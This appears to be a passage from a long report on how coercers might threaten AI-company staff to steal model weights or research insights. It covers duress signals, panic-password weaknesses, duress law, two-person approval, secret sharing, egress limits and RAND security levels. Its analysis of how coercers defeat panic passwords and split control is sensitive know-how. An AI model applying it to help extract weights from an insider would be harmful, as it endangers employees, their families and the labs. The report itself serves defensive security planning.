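### Does suspicion stop people from reporting?

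The main objection to vetting by origin is that employees who already feel like suspects will not report threats. In the earlier model of a threatened employee's choice, someone whose family is well protected reports only if R, the harm to her from suspicion and lost access, is below 10. Dismissing a colleague because his parents live in Wuhan may push R above 10.

Vetting that removes some targets could still do more harm than good if it makes the remaining staff less likely to report threats. Suppose a coercer would threaten ten employees over several years and half would report it, so five comply. Vetting removes two of these targets. If only 30 percent of the other eight now report, 5.6 comply on average. With these invented numbers, vetting increases the number who comply if the share who report falls below 37.5 percent.

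The evidence that reporting would fall is indirect. Xie and colleagues studied academics' fear of federal investigators, and nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would tell their employer about a threat. A drop is plausible, since people who are afraid to apply for a grant would presumably also be afraid to report contact from a foreign intelligence service. But some employees would report anyway, because they are frightened for their families and want help.

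Defenders of stricter checks reply that a few jobs justify them. Someone who can copy the model weights without anyone else's help could hand over years of work in an afternoon, so it seems reasonable to learn more about that person than about a colleague who writes documentation. Checking only people in these jobs also does less damage to trust, provided everyone in the role is checked. It may also protect an employee if it leads to a move to a job without that access, since a coercer would then gain little by threatening them.

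I find this reply fairly convincing for the weights but much less convincing for algorithmic insights. Hundreds of researchers may know those insights, and checking every researcher who does would bring back most of the drawbacks of a general test.

How a company responds to the answers in a background check matters more than which questions it asks. SEAD 4 counts prompt reporting of threats in a person's favor and treats failure to disclose foreign associations as a reason to refuse a clearance. Yet the man in the 2026 appeal had admitted nearly everything the government alleged about his wife's family, and still lost. An employee who expects the same from her company has a reason to hide that she is in touch with her parents. A company could promise that no one will lose their job or pay for disclosing relatives, and that disclosure can lead at most to a transfer or to a second person having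 to approve certain actions.

### Support measures

Travel advice is probably the cheapest form of support. Harvey notes that the State Department tells Americans to exercise increased caution in mainland China, partly because of exit bans. A company could suggest that an employee meet her parents in a third country, lend her a blank laptop, and agree with her on whom to call if she cannot leave. It should be careful about forbidding the trip, because many people would rather hide such a visit than miss it. The engineer in Harvey's case went to China four times between 2018 and 2024 to see family.

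Immigration help matters because a threatened employee may depend on her employer for the right to stay in the country. After losing a job, workers on the common H-1B visa usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. Sponsoring them for permanent residence reduces the fear of having to leave, though applicants born in China often wait years for it. A company could also promise to keep an employee on the payroll while it looks into a threat.

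Relocation can mean moving the employee or moving her relatives. A few weeks in another apartment may help if someone has followed her home, but it doesn't protect a father in Wuhan. Moving him to the United States would prevent him from being used to pressure her there. However, only adult US citizens can sponsor their parents for permanent residence, and permanent residents usually have to wait five years to become citizens. The parents must also be willing and able to leave. The engineer in Harvey's case had brought over his wife's parents by 2025, but his own father, who had survived a stroke, was still in China.

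An employee may also need a lawyer, especially if she has already handed something over. The company's lawyers represent the company, so it would have to pay for an independent one, as MIT did for Chen. This seems to me the most valuable promise on the list for an employee deciding whether to confess, because it gives her someone to talk to who is not obliged to tell her employer.

No leading AI developer appears to have published a program for staff whose relatives face threats. Anthropic states in its job advertisements that it sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer, but this is a recruitment benefit. Constantin reports mostly restricted areas, access rules and monitoring at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI has hired an FBI veteran, Aristedes Mahairas, to run corporate security, and Anthropic has a former CIA deputy director, David Cohen, on an advisory council. People with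 such backgrounds may well help threatened staff quietly. If so, the companies would do better to tell all new employees that this help exists.

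## Duress signals and reporting channels

An employer cannot help a threatened employee until it knows about the threat, and what she needs to report it depends mainly on how much time she has. If a gang seizes her family overnight and sends her to work in the morning, she needs a signal that takes seconds and that the gang won't notice. If officials visit her parents every few weeks for a year, she has many chances to speak up in private but may doubt that it would help.

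### Signals for a threat that lasts hours

A duress signal lets a person tell colleagues that they are acting under threat without alerting the coercer. The simplest is an agreed phrase, and more elaborate ones are built into an alarm or a login.

| Signal | What the employee does | What the coercer sees | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duress word | Works an agreed phrase into a phone call, such as a question about an invoice that doesn't exist | An ordinary conversation | The colleague plays along, hangs up and calls security |
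| Silent alarm | Presses a hidden button | Nothing, if she is careful | Control room staff assess the alarm and call the police |
| Panic password | Logs in with a second password | A normal login | The system lets her in, perhaps with less access, and alerts security |

Suppose a man forces a researcher to log in to work from her kitchen while he stands behind her. She types the panic password, and he sees her usual desktop. The company's server marks the session as under duress, holds back any large transfer while her screen shows slow progress, and alerts the security officer on duty. The officer calls the police and does not call her. The police then have to learn who is in the house before they do anything the man could notice.

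The manager at Chase Manhattan who phoned a disguised message to a colleague seems to have improvised a duress word, and he was lucky that the colleague understood. Agreeing on a phrase beforehand relies less on luck, but people forget phrases they never use, and a terrified person may forget even more, as happened in the Brink's-Mat robbery. Alternatively, a night engineer who always ends her check-in call with the same few words can signal duress by leaving them off. She has less to remember, but engineers who forget the words because they are distracted would raise false alarms.

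US nuclear regulations focus more on the people who send and receive alarms than on duress codes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* does not mention duress alarms. It requires plants to isolate the guard who controls the last entry point inside a bullet-resisting structure, so that the guard can respond or summon help. Plants must also staff at least two alarm stations around the clock, and an operator in one cannot switch off a detection point unless the operator in the other knows and agrees. Operators must assess every alarm and record its cause. Plants must test their link to the local police at least once a day and, where practicable, keep agreements with them that include estimated response times. An AI company that installed panic buttons without any of these measures would have nobody ready to respond.

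### Signals when the hostages are somewhere else

In a tiger kidnapping, the hostages are usually in a different place from the employee. RANE's *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006) describes armed men who broke into a businessman's home in County Tyrone and held his family while he went to his workplace for the money. They got about $18,000. If he had signaled for help, visible police cars at the workplace could have endangered his family.

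The two officials in the Northern Bank robbery could probably have passed a colleague a note during the day, but had little reason to believe it would help their families. The usefulness of a duress signal therefore depends on the response employees expect. Staff need to know in advance that a signal will not bring anyone to their desk, that the company will appear to go along with the coercer, and that finding the hostages comes first.

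Consultants and insurers give advice on preparing for an attack. In Professional Security's *Tiger kidnap warning*, a consultancy suggests briefing staff, encouraging them to report suspicions, having a third party monitor the premises remotely, and writing a crisis plan. Remote monitoring is useful because the gang cannot easily threaten someone in another city. AXA XL's *Tiger Kidnappings* recommends profiling employees who handle large amounts of cash, including where their families live, the routes they take and their activities outside work. BankersOnline, a website for American bankers, refers to a profile form for branch managers and head tellers whom kidnappers might take to the vault.

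Such a profile could save the police hours, but it is also almost exactly what Igor D'iu allegedly compiled. A company should keep these files only for the few people most at risk, let almost nobody open them, and log every time someone does. AXA XL likewise advises strict security around employees' personal details.

### When the coercer knows about the code

A company cannot train thousands of people to use panic passwords and keep the scheme secret, so designers have to assume that the coercer knows how it works and lacks only the passwords. *Panic Passwords*, a 2008 paper by Clark and Hengartner, two computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, starts from this assumption. It also assumes that the coercer can watch the victim type, make her log in more than once, and make her write down every password she knows so that he can choose among them.

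Clark and Hengartner show that the familiar scheme, with one regular and one panic password, works only against some coercers. A burglar who wants to enter an office without setting off any alarm will fail if he makes the employee enter both passwords, because the panic password sets one off. His best option is to demand both and pick one at random, which gives him a 50 percent chance of avoiding the alarm. Clark and Hengartner think the risk of getting caught would probably deter him.

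The panic-code scheme fails if the coercer needs only one genuine login and doesn't mind an alarm. In one example, a cash machine hands out marked bills when the customer enters a panic PIN. A robber makes her withdraw money twice with different PINs, so one of the two bundles must be clean, and he can work out which one later. A foreign intelligence service that wants model weights resembles this robber, because an alarm in California does it little harm once it has the genuine file.

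| Scheme | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two passwords | One is regular and one signals panic | The coercer demands a login with each |
| Two passwords with a lock | Using both within a set period locks the account until the coercer has had to leave | The coercer may know that she has just used the regular one, or may be able to wait |
| Anything but the real password | Every other entry signals panic | Every typing mistake raises an alarm |
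| Password plus PIN | The right password with a wrong PIN signals panic | A mistyped PIN raises an alarm, and she has to reveal the password |
| Five dictionary words | Any other five dictionary words signal panic, and everything else is invalid | Some typing mistakes produce another real word |

The lock works the same way whichever password she enters first, so the robber learns nothing from it. It suits an office badly because an employee who logs in several times a day has nearly always used her regular password recently. If she enters a different one under threat and the account locks, the coercer knows that it was the panic password.

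The five-word scheme resists coercion better. The standard Unix dictionary has about 25,000 words, which gives roughly 10²² five-word combinations. If the coercer tells her to write down ten passwords, she can invent ten false ones, and he has no way to tell that the real one is missing. Clark and Hengartner point out that he could instead make her reset her password, so for serious uses they suggest creating and resetting passwords in a controlled place, free of coercion. At an AI company, this could be the security desk.

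A panic login could also open a decoy, such as a set of false files. Clark and Hengartner could not find a general defense for this case. If two passwords open different sets of files, at least one set is false, and the coercer can keep demanding more, so a company would need an endless supply of convincing fakes. Even one decoy model would be hard to produce, since a thief can run it and compare it with the company's public product. A decoy might still delay the coercer by a few hours, which could be enough if the police are looking for hostages.

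Destroying the data is simpler. Bandie's *pam_panic*, a Linux login module, wipes the keys to an encrypted disk when the user enters a panic password. An AI company has other copies of its files, so it would lose little by installing something similar on laptops. But a coercer would quickly find that he can't read the disk and might retaliate against the employee or her family, so the module seems better suited to a stolen laptop than to a kidnapping.

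Clark and Hengartner wrote when there was almost no academic research on panic passwords, and they asked for studies with real users. Their analysis of what a coercer could work out is convincing, but it cannot show whether a terrified person would remember the panic password or dare to use it.

### How many alarms would be false

People mistype passwords, so a company with panic passwords will get false alarms. To use invented numbers, 2,000 staff who each log in five times a day, 250 days a year, produce 2.5 million logins a year. If one login in 100,000 is a panic password entered by mistake, the company gets 25 false alarms a year, or about one every two weeks. If it has one real case a century, only about one alarm in 2,500 is real.

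Sending armed police every time someone enters a duress code would be reckless, because in nearly every case they would confront an employee who had made a typing mistake. Calling the employee to ask whether she meant to use the code would be worse in a real case, since the coercer may be listening. The first response has to be quiet, easy to carry out, and harmless if the alarm is false. The system could slow large transfers from her account for an hour, which would look like an ordinary network problem. Meanwhile, the security officer on duty could check where she is logging in from and what she is trying to open.

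The officer could then call with a routine question that has one agreed answer for "I'm fine" and another for "I'm not". Suppose that 80 percent of real victims manage to give the second answer, and 2 percent of safe employees give it by mistake. The call would then cut false alarms from 25 a year to one every two years. Only about one in 60 of the remaining alarms would be real, but a company could reasonably involve the police every two years, provided the police know how uncertain the alarm is.

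The choice of code greatly affects these numbers. Clark and Hengartner illustrate the two-password scheme with a panic PIN that swaps the last two digits of the regular one. It is easy to remember, but swapping neighboring digits is also a common mistake. If that mistake happened once in 10,000 logins, the company would get 250 false alarms a year, or one every working day, and the officer would soon stop taking them seriously.

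Giving panic passwords only to the people who most need them would help more. If 20 employees can copy the model weights, together they log in 25,000 times a year and produce one false alarm every four years at the original error rate. If half of all real cases involve these 20, about one alarm in 50 is real, even without a call to check. The other 1,980 employees could use a spoken duress word, which a typo can't trigger.

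### Pressure that lasts months

An employee whose parents get regular visits from the police needs someone to tell and a reason to tell them. A secret duress code is unnecessary in her case because nobody is watching her type.

Her colleagues may notice that something is wrong, but organizations are bad at passing on such warnings. In their guide to insider threats, Bunn and Sagan partly blame incentives that discourage reporting and managers who assume the problem exists only in other organizations. One of their examples is Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Fellow officers had worried about his extreme views, yet his official evaluations stayed favorable. Reporting a colleague can take months and end a career, whereas saying nothing usually has no consequences. A colleague may also like the coerced person and not want to start an investigation.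 A company could make reporting easier by letting staff say "I'm worried about her" to someone whose job is to offer help.

The best-known example of an employee reporting an approach involved a bribe. In the summer of 2020, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered a worker at Tesla's Nevada factory money, eventually $1 million, to plant malicious software in the company's network so that the conspirators could steal data and demand a ransom for it. The worker told Tesla, which told the FBI, and the worker then kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents listened. The agents arrested him that August. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody.

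The Tesla worker gave up money he had not yet received, and nobody is known to have threatened his family, so the case is weak evidence of how many coerced employees would come forward. It shows that a company can pass a report to the FBI quickly, and that an employee can keep appearing to cooperate while investigators work. Press reports described the worker as a Russian speaker without US citizenship, so a company that refused to hire such people would have turned away the person who stopped the plot.

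No study seems to have tested what persuades coerced employees to report. The measures that seem most likely to help follow from what an employee stands to lose by complying or by reporting.

A company should tell staff how many people will learn of a duress report, and ideally who they are. It should also admit that confidentiality has limits, since it may have to inform the FBI and a court could later demand its records. Employees who discover these limits only after reporting will warn others.

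The company can't let a threatened employee keep the ability to copy model weights by herself, but it could restrict her access without changing her pay, title or team. If it regularly changes everyone's access, neither her colleagues nor the coercer will learn much from a change to hers.

Local police can watch an employee's house, but neither they nor the company can protect her father in Wuhan, and she will know if anyone pretends otherwise. The company can truthfully tell her that officials abroad cannot easily find out about a quiet report, while complying gives them a reason to come back. This is a weaker promise than protection, but she may find it easier to believe.

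Someone who grew up where the police work for the people threatening her is unlikely to call a stranger at the FBI. The company could invite an agent from the local field office to speak to new staff and give them the agent's direct number, so that they have a contact they have already met. It should also tell employees they may call without telling the company first, because some will trust their employer less than the FBI.

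### What AI developers have published

No leading AI developer appears to have published a duress procedure for its staff. Public accounts of OpenAI's staff training and Anthropic's share filing describe no duress word, panic password or contact for someone whose family is under threat.

The publicly known reporting channels are meant for whistleblowing rather than duress. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers arising from the company's own activities. A threatened employee could probably use such a channel to make first contact, but would have to reveal their identity to get protection.

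The companies may have procedures that they keep private. They have good reason to keep the code words and response plan secret, but much less reason to hide that a procedure exists, since a sound one has to work even against a coercer who knows about it. Disclosing that it exists might also discourage coercers, who would have to wonder whether each login had silently triggered an alarm.

### When the employee has already complied

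American courts can excuse a crime committed under duress, but only under narrow conditions. *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, requires an immediate threat of death or serious bodily injury, a well-grounded fear that the coercer will carry it out, and no reasonable opportunity to escape the harm.

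Juan Manuel Contento-Pachon drove a taxi in Bogotá. A passenger offered him a driving job that turned out to be smuggling cocaine. When he refused, the man recited private details about him and said his wife and three-year-old child would die if he did not cooperate. Contento-Pachon swallowed 129 balloons of cocaine and flew to Los Angeles, where he agreed to an x-ray at customs. He said he had not gone to the police because he believed traffickers paid them.

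The trial judge did not let the defendant argue duress. The judge thought the threats were not immediate because they depended on a future refusal, and that the defendant could have fled or sought help in the weeks before the flight. The appeals court reversed the conviction because a jury should have decided whether those options were reasonable, but it did not find that he had acted under duress. One of the three judges dissented, noting that the defendant had spent long periods away from the traffickers.

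A defendant also has to prove duress. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), Keshia Dixon had bought guns illegally and said her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she didn't. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that she had to show duress was more likely than not, and that prosecutors did not have to disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The justices reasoned that a threatened person still knows what she is doing, as would normally be true of an employee who copies a file she knows she may not take. The employee's only evidence might be one phone call from a number that no longer works, so a note or a message to a lawyer written at the time could matter a great deal.

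The duress defense also depends on the kind of threat. In *United States v. Hernandez-Torres*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that its earlier decisions had required specific and direct threats of physical harm, and contrasted the case with one in which a drug cartel had kidnapped the defendant's father. A threat that names the researcher's father and sets a deadline of Friday could well meet this standard. An official's warning to her parents that they will all be "in trouble" probably would not, and neither would a threat to freeze a bank account, revoke a passport or reveal an affair. Much of the known pressure on relatives in China would therefore not support the defense.

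She would have the most difficulty showing that she had no reasonable escape. A prosecutor would point out that she was in California, alone for most of the week, with a phone. Her best answer is that the FBI could not have protected her father. The elements of duress that the Supreme Court assumed in Dixon's case support this answer, because they define a legal alternative as a chance both to refuse the crime and to avoid the threatened harm. In Contento-Pachon's case, the judges also accepted that going to the police might not be a reasonable way out. The same court later ruled similarly for Chi Tong Kuok, the buyer of defense equipment who said he feared for a relative. But these rulings only let a jury hear the defense, and a jury might well reject it.

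A coerced employee may not even be allowed to present a duress defense at trial. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Ibarra-Pino* (2011), a driver told agents that men had threatened to kill him and his family unless he took a vehicle across the border. The trial judge said she would bar the defense unless he offered evidence for every element of duress before the trial. Gradual pressure makes this especially hard, since an employee who has passed on documents for two years has to explain why she never had a reasonable chance to stop.

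A good reporting channel would make a duress defense harder still, because a prosecutor could cite it as a way out that the employee ignored. Employers should still have one, but they should not suggest to staff that the law will forgive them if they comply with a coercer's demands.

Someone who has already complied should still come forward quickly. The court in United States v. Contento-Pachon did not require every defendant to surrender afterward, but it did ask whether Contento-Pachon had gone to the authorities at the first reasonable opportunity. An employee who copies a file on Friday and calls the FBI on Saturday has a much stronger claim to have done so than one who waits for investigators to find her. Even if a duress defense would fail, prosecutors can decline to charge her, and a judge can consider the threat at sentencing.

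## Limiting what one coerced employee can do

Duress signals and reporting channels help only if a frightened employee decides to use them. A company can also arrange its work so that one employee's compliance is not enough. If copying the model weights requires three people, a coercer who threatens only one of them cannot get the weights, and if he knows this beforehand he has little reason to try.

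A rule that no employee can copy a file alone deters a coercer only if he knows about it. An employee who truthfully says she can't copy the file sounds much like one who is lying to protect it, and the coercer may hurt someone before he believes her. So it helps to announce the rule, even if the company keeps the details private.

### Time locks and split control in banks

Banks faced the problem of coerced employees in the nineteenth century. In January 1876 a gang in Northampton, Massachusetts, held a cashier and his household overnight until he gave up the vault's combinations, then stole about $1.6 million in cash and securities. Robberies like this helped lockmakers sell the time lock, which keeps a vault shut until a preset hour, even for someone with the right combination. With a time lock in place, a gang that seizes a cashier at midnight has to hold him until the bank opens.

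A time lock may not protect a bank employee if robbers don't believe it prevents him from opening the safe. In September 1876, the James–Younger gang ordered Joseph Lee Heywood, the acting cashier of a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, to open the safe. He falsely told them that a time lock made this impossible, and one of the robbers shot him dead.

Modern banks use time-delay locks, which open some minutes after someone enters the code, and split control, in which two employees each hold one of two keys or half of a combination. In the Northern Bank robbery, split control forced the gang to use more men and take over a second house, but it also put more people in danger.

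Afterward the bank withdrew its own banknotes from circulation and issued new ones, which made much of the stolen money hard to spend. An AI developer has no equivalent remedy, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model.

A 2009 robbery in Dublin showed how much these controls depend on the people who operate them. A gang held the girlfriend and relatives of Shane Travers, a Bank of Ireland employee, hostage, and he carried €7.6 million out of a city-center branch. His colleagues reportedly knew about the hostages and let him take the money. Ireland's justice minister, Dermot Ahern, complained that the bank had not followed the procedure it had agreed with the police, who heard about the robbery too late to stop it.

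Nobody seems to have published figures showing whether tiger kidnappings fell after banks tightened their controls. The nearest evidence is about ordinary robberies. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Gerard McGrath reported in 1990 that robberies of Australian betting shops fell after the shops kept less cash within reach, partly by using time-locked safes.

Some gangs may have moved to easier targets. The hostage-taking in County Tyrone and the many recent attacks on cryptocurrency holders both involved people who could hand over the money without going through a bank's controls. But rising cryptocurrency prices would also explain the attacks on holders, so these cases are weak evidence that gangs switched targets.

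### How much does a second person help?

In this example with invented numbers, each person the coercer approaches complies with probability 0.6, reports in time to stop the theft with probability 0.3, and refuses without telling anyone with probability 0.1. The coercer approaches exactly as many people as he needs, and each decides independently.

| People the coercer needs | Chance that all comply | Chance that at least one reports in time |
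|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 30% |
| Two | 36% | 51% |
| Three | 22% | 66% |

If each coerced employee independently has a 60 percent chance of complying and a 30 percent chance of reporting the threat, each additional person the coercer needs multiplies the chance that all comply by 0.6. Requiring two people instead of one raises the coercer's chance of failure from 40 percent to 64 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). It also raises the chance that at least one person reports the threat from 30 percent to 51 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

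The coercer does better if he can replace people who refuse but don't report him. With many possible replacements, only a report stops him. If each person complies with probability 0.6 and reports him with probability 0.3, he gets each approval he needs with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 67 percent. If he needs one, two or three approvals, his chance of success becomes 67, 44 or 30 percent. A company should therefore keep the pool of possible approvers small.

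These figures depend heavily on the approvers deciding independently. If a gang seizes two colleagues together, they will probably decide together, and the chance of success returns to about 60 percent. If a quarter of attacks happen this way and the rest follow the table, the coercer's chance of success under a two-person rule is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 36 = 42 percent. Choosing approvers who live in different cities and don't travel together would make it harder to seize both at once.

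Two approvers may also fail to act independently when the coercer threatens only one of them. As in Dublin, a colleague who learns about the hostages may approve out of compassion, or the second person may approve by habit. If approvers accept 95 percent of plausible requests, a coercer who threatens one person succeeds 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 percent of the time, only three percentage points less than with no second approver.

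### Five controls and what they leave open

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contains the most detailed public list of controls for model weights. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts in security and AI. It defines five security levels, and insiders first count as adversaries at level 3.

Reducing the number of people with access is the simplest control. At level 3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights under a limit on output, at most 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Everyone else can use the model through software that returns answers but not the weights. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

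Someone among the 20 is still worth threatening, and someone outside the group can still tell a coercer who they are. The control doesn't change how likely any of them is to give in, but a company can protect 20 families, or agree on a personal duress procedure with each of the 20, which would be difficult with 2,000 people.

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for a sensitive act or to approve it first. RAND recommends the rule at security level 3 for changes to security-sensitive code, and recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve every full copy of the weights. A coerced employee could still misuse whatever access doesn't require approval, or submit a request with a believable reason. The second person therefore needs enough time and knowledge to ask why the copy is necessary, and enough standing to refuse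 a manager.

Under k-of-n approval, an action needs approval from any k of n named people. The company can enforce this with mathematics instead of a policy, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key that decrypts the weights is 7, and any two of five people should be able to recover it. The company picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Two people can draw the line and read off the 7, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If the company wants to require three people, it uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

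Spare approvers matter because staff fall ill and go on vacation. If each person is unavailable 10 percent of the time, two named approvers are both available only 81 percent of the time, but at least two of five are available more than 99.9 percent of the time. The larger pool also gives a coercer more people to target. A coerced approver can hand over her own share, but it is useless alone. Once enough people have approved, the weights are whole again inside the computer, so the company still has to control what anyone can do with them there.

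At level 4, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours between someone proposing a change to the code that guards the weights and the change taking effect, so that several people can see it and block it. A coerced employee can still start the process and wait, but the delay gives her and her colleagues a day to notice or report the problem, which may be long enough for the police to start looking for hostages. The delay only helps if someone looks at the request in the meantime, and it could also mean that a gang holds her family for longer.

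An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. It works for model weights because the files are so large. For example, copying a 2-terabyte model out of the network takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second. If someone threatened an employee into copying the weights, the slower speed would give the company more than two weeks to notice before the copy finished.

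RAND proposes much tighter limits at its higher levels:

| Limit on data leaving | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | About 18.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's level 5) | 40 months |
| 5 percent of the weights' size a year (RAND's level 4) | 20 years |

For a model of this size, the level 5 cap looks looser than the level 4 one, but level 5 also requires several people to review whatever leaves. RAND advises companies to set limits on the assumption that a thief needs far less than the full file, perhaps a tenth of it or less. If a thief needs only a tenth, the 18.5 days shrink to less than two.

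The experts argued over egress limits more than almost anything else. Some called them an extremely useful tool that need not obstruct legitimate work, and others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The limits are much easier to apply to research computers than to computers that serve customers, which helps explain the disagreement. A yearly limit of 5 percent of 2 terabytes is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits a second, less than half the speed of an old dial-up modem. Text takes roughly four bytes per token (a token is about three-quarters of a word), so 100 gigabytes is about 25 billion tokens. If 10 million customers each received 1,000 tokens a day, they would use up the year's allowance in two and a half days. The limit applies to each protected group of machines, so a company could serve more people by running more groups, but it would then have more places to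 guard.

An egress limit does little to stop a coerced employee from taking something small, such as a password, a design document or a few pages of code, because the transfer would stay under any practical limit.

### RAND's five levels against a coerced insider

RAND defined each level by the adversary a system should withstand, and asked the experts how likely each adversary was to succeed with each of 38 kinds of attack, including extortion. A score of 1 means that a single attempt has at most a 20 percent chance of getting the attacker closer to obtaining the weights of an average technology company with only basic security. A 4 means a 60 to 80 percent chance, and a 5 means more than 80 percent.

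| Level | Adversary the system should withstand | Measures that bear on a coerced insider | That adversary's score for extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant staff; a log of who opened the weights | 1 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive actions; insiders fall outside the level's scope | 1 |
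| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on access; two approvers; output quotas; background checks for everyone, and screening every six months for people with access | 4 |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Output limits built into hardware; a 24-hour review; no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network; nobody works with the weights alone; physical protection and counterintelligence support for staff with access | 5 |

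The extortion scores are rough averages of expert opinions, which varied widely for attacks that work through people. They are estimates of what an attacker could do, so they don't contradict the small share of spies in the American record who were coerced.

RAND rated extortion as feasible for the criminals and insiders at level 3, yet it recommended protecting employees from threats only at level 5. A company at level 3 or 4 would therefore depend on access limits to reduce the damage from an employee who gives in. RAND also describes a slower kind of extortion, in which a coercer persuades an employee to do something that seems trivial, such as copying a file, and then threatens to expose her for it. Access limits would help here too, by preventing her from copying the file.

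The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any adversary, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

No framework appears to have replaced these levels by late 2026, but RAND has extended them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five levels for weights and adds five parallel ones for the knowledge behind the models. A company can choose a level for each separately, for example by protecting its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

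### What developers say about insiders

Anthropic's own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), ties the required protection to what a model can do. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security and deployment measures that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's announcement at the time mentioned two-person authorization for access to weights and early limits on egress bandwidth, and explained that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage.

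Just before that launch, Anthropic narrowed the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from May 14, 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic was counting any insider with access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated.

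The change matters a great deal for coercion because a researcher whose parents are being visited by security officers is close to the plain meaning of a state-compromised insider, and people with access to the weights are the ones worth threatening. Anthropic's controls might still stop such a researcher, since a two-person rule works whatever the person's motive, but the company did not promise this under that standard.

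Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, announcing version 3.0 in February as a voluntary framework with more transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on July 8. It is organized around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and covers the ASLs in an appendix. The 2025 exclusion is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to promise then, but it may not reflect what the company promises now. Outsiders have no good reason to assume that the current policy covers sophisticated insiders unless Anthropic says so plainly.

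OpenAI wrote in 2024 that several people must approve access to the storage that holds its sensitive research weights, which is a version of k-of-n approval, though it did not publish the number of approvers. It also wrote that computers in that environment can connect only to approved internet destinations, which is an egress control.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. Its 2025 versions recommend level 2 for several thresholds at which a model could help people cause serious harm, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, so a company could meet that recommendation without planning for a coerced employee.

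The EU's voluntary code of practice goes a little further than these company policies by committing signatories to name the adversaries their security should withstand, including insiders. It still leaves signatories to choose most of the controls. None of these documents lets outsiders check how many people at a company can copy its weights today, which would be the most useful single number.

### Why the same limits don't work for insights

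All of these controls work only if the valuable information is somewhere the company controls, but many algorithmic insights are in researchers' heads. A 500-word explanation of a training method is about 3 kilobytes, and would pass through the 10-megabit limit in under 3 milliseconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their 2025 workshop pointed out that someone could give away an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, in a phone call or a conversation at a party. The experts consistently treated attacks through people as the highest priority. The attacks listed in the report include extortion, pressure on former employees, and drawing out information from staff who don't realize it is happening.

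Former employees are a particular problem for a company that relies on access limits. The company can close a researcher's accounts on her last day, but she keeps what she knows, and a coercer can threaten her a year later, when she no longer has a security team to call. She may not realize that the company considers a technique she uses every day to be secret.

A company can't apply a two-person rule to an employee's memory, but it can limit what each employee knows, an approach called compartmentalization. At the second of the security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest for insights, a company would share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, it would set up formal compartments with lists of authorized people. At the fourth, it would separate the compartments cryptographically and require two people or a team to open the most sensitive material.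 At the fifth, nobody would belong to more than one of the top compartments, and staff would work only in approved locations, face travel restrictions and possibly live on site.

The two-person requirement at the fourth level protects a document, but anyone who has read it with a colleague can later describe it alone. Compartments limit how much that person can describe. If a company divides its secrets into ten compartments and a coerced researcher belongs to one, the coercer gets about a tenth of the secrets, or more if he has chosen her well. A single compact idea may still give him most of what he wanted.

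Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so dividing information into compartments slows research. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures would be effective but burdensome, and disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified the burden. The strictest measures would also intrude on employees' private lives, and the people most affected may already feel like suspects. Travel restrictions would at least spare researchers the risk of an exit ban.

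The harm from one coerced conversation is limited. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Some methods stay valuable for years, but others last only weeks before a competitor finds them independently or something better replaces them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A coercer who learned one technique would therefore soon fall behind unless he obtained newer ones.

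## Violent insider scenarios at data centers

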